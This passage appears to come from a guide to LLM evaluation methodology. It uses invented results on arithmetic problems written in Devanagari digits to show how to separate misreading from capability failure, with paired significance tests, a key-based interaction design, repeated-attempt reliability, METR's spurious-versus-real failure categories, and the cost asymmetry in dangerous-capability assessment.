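| Read correctly | 140 | 126 | 119 | 7 |
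| Misread | 60 | 54 | 1 | 53 |
| All | 200 | 180 | 120 | 60 |

Of the net loss of 60 correct answers, 53 (88%) came from problems the model misread. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on the problems it read correctly, and from 90% to 2% on those it misread.

This is strong evidence that misreading is associated with the losses, but it doesn't prove that misreading caused them. The misread problems weren't harder in their original form, since the model solved 90% of both groups, but they may have become harder after the change for another reason. For instance, long numbers written in Devanagari digits may split into many tokens, which could make them harder to copy and to calculate with, even when the model identifies them correctly.

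The reading check also took place in a separate conversation, so the model may have read the numbers differently while solving the problem. The evaluator can test this by comparing the model's answers with its misreadings. Suppose the model copied ४८ as 43. If its answer is correct for 43, it probably misread the number the same way both times. If 41 of the 59 wrong answers in the misread group fit this pattern, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

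Asking the model to copy the numbers at the start of its solution would bring the check closer to the task. But the request might also make the model read more carefully, so the evaluator should compare results with and without it.

### A paired test of the loss

Because each problem appears in both forms, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which compares two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same items. Let b be the number of problems that the model solved only in the original form, and c the number it solved only after the change. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version of the test:

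χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

The formula excludes problems with the same result in both forms, because they provide no evidence of a difference. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The totals in the example don't determine b and c, so suppose they are as follows:

| Result of the reading check | Lost (b) | Gained (c) | Net loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.14 |
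| Misread | 53 | 0 | 53 | < 0.001 |
| All | 65 | 5 | 60 | < 0.001 |

For all 200 problems, χ² = 59² / 70 ≈ 49.7, so the change clearly lowered the score. For the problems that the model read correctly, b + c is only 17. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) recommends an exact version of the test when this sum is below 25. The exact test treats each of the 17 changes as a coin toss, in which case a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time.

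For cases where the model read the Devanagari digits correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the digits' effect runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 11 points. The evaluator therefore can't conclude either that the digits hurt the model in these cases or that they did no harm.

If the same net loss of 7 had come from seven lost problems and no gains, the p-value would be 0.016. An evaluator who keeps only the totals can't distinguish these cases.

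Very small score differences may be impossible to settle. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), exactly one of two models was right on 241 items, but their total scores differed by only one item. Confirming such a difference was estimated to require about 2.4 million items.

### A two-by-two comparison

To test whether misreading causes the losses, the evaluator has to change how well the model can read the numbers and leave the arithmetic alone. One way is to add a key that lists ten digit symbols and their values. Half of the prompts include the key to Devanagari digits. The other half include a key of the same length to Thai digits, which is useless here. The evaluator tests every problem with both keys and in both kinds of digits, with these invented results:

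| Digits in the problem | Solved with the Thai key | Solved with the Devanagari key |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 179 | 180 |
| Devanagari | 121 | 168 |

The correct key raises the score by 47 on the Devanagari problems and by 1 on the originals. The difference between these gains, 46, is called the interaction, and it measures how much more the key helps with the unfamiliar digits. Problem difficulty can't explain it because all four conditions use the same problems, and key length can't explain it because both keys are equally long.

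The share of the loss that the key restores is

(168 − 121) / (179 − 121) ≈ 81%.

This ratio becomes unreliable when the original loss is small, because a few answers can then change it greatly. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator can draw 200 problems at random from the set, allowing repeats and keeping each problem's four results together, and then recalculate the interaction. Doing this a few thousand times gives a range of plausible values.

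In the typing-error study, the researchers restored the original words' embeddings, the original attention pattern, or both. In Gemma-2-9B, neither change improved accuracy by itself, but the two together recovered 45% of the lost accuracy, so testing them only separately would have suggested that neither mattered. This experiment requires access to the model's internal activity, whereas the experiment with keys works with any service.

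The result with the keys would be good evidence that the model failed mainly because it could not interpret the symbols. It would not show that the model can calculate directly in Devanagari digits, since it may convert them to ordinary digits first. Supporters of the robustness view could reasonably say that the model's arithmetic still depends on a familiar notation.

### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

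A score of 120 out of 200 could come from a model that always solves the same 120 problems, or from one that has a 60% chance of solving each problem. Four attempts per problem would distinguish them:

| Model | Solved at least once in four attempts | Solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 120 problems | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on each problem | 97% | 13% |

The first pattern would fit a model that always misreads certain digits, and the second would fit one that can solve almost every problem, but not reliably.

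*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, some with images, that are easy for most people and come in groups of four closely related versions. It used a lenient measure, which requires only one success in four, and a strict measure, which requires consistent success across related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They all scored 100% on the lenient measure and averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Across the 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

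A gap like this doesn't prove that the changes between related prompts caused the failures. A model with a 97% chance of success on every attempt would succeed four times in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if the wording never changed. The exam also doesn't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, and on which failure would seem absurd to people.

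### METR's spurious and real failures

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, offers guidelines for deciding which failures should count against a model:

| Kind of failure | Definition | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix works across nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it and test again, or count the attempt as a success |
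| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve the model on practice tasks, then count any failures that remain |
| Trade-off | An easy fix for one task may cause problems in others | A browsing tool needs special code for one website | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and count any failures that remain |

METR counts a task as faulty if it contains unintended difficulties that affect the model but not the people it is compared with. Unusual token boundaries can fit this description. How easy the failure is to fix depends on how the input must be changed. Converting Devanagari digits to 0–9 is safe in almost any arithmetic problem, so failures to read them are close to spurious. NFKC normalization is a trade-off, because it makes Unicode bold letters readable but can change formulas. If a model reads the numbers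 correctly but adds them wrongly, the failure looks like a real capability failure.

Some spurious failures come from a model's habits. METR expects that an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct these failures, and that they would recur in the same direction. For example, a model might always read the Devanagari digit ४ (4) as 9, rather than make a different mistake each time. METR describes its categories as informed guesses and had not tested whether real failures fit them neatly.

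Fixing the reading problem and retesting is usually safer than counting failures as successes. In the invented example, counting all 60 misread problems as solved would raise the score from 120 to 179, even though the model solved only 54 of them in ordinary digits. Retesting with the Devanagari key gives 168. METR notes that evaluators may overestimate a model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious, and may underestimate it if they misclassify failures in other ways.

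### Which mistake costs more

An evaluator who underrates a dangerous capability may lead a company to release a model without enough safeguards. People who want to misuse the model can then train it further if they obtain its weights, or try many prompts until one works. METR therefore recommends measuring what a model could do after moderate improvement, not only what it does now.

An evaluator who overrates a model's reliability exposes users to errors they don't expect. One wrong total in an accounting tool may do little harm, but thousands of users may get wrong totals, and a wrong drug dose could be fatal.

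A simple calculation shows how costs affect the evidence an evaluator needs. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected cost when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If missing a capability would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for ruling it out is a 5% probability that the model has it. Failure on oddly formatted questions alone would rarely lower the probability that far. False alarms still do harm, and METR designed its evaluation protocol to avoid being overly conservative.

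The same results can therefore support different decisions. Someone assessing danger should give more weight to the 168 problems that the model solved with the key, and treat that number as a minimum. A company whose customers type Devanagari digits should use the 120 that the model solved without the key, unless it plans to add the key or convert the digits for them.

The following patterns assume that the correct answer stayed the same:

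| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The loss is no larger than the variation between runs of the original | There is no clear evidence that the change matters |
| The model misreads the text, its wrong answers fit the misreadings, and help with reading restores success | Most of the loss comes from input-processing failures |
| The model reads the text correctly during the task but still fails, even with help | The fault is at a later step, which is a capability failure only if that step belongs to the tested capability |
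| New tokens for the same text lower the score | Tokenization contributes to the loss, through misreading or unfamiliarity |
| A control with intact tokens causes the same loss | Fragmentation isn't necessary for the loss, and rarity or added work may explain it |
| The model solves most changed problems at least once but few of them every time | The capability is within reach but unreliable in this format |
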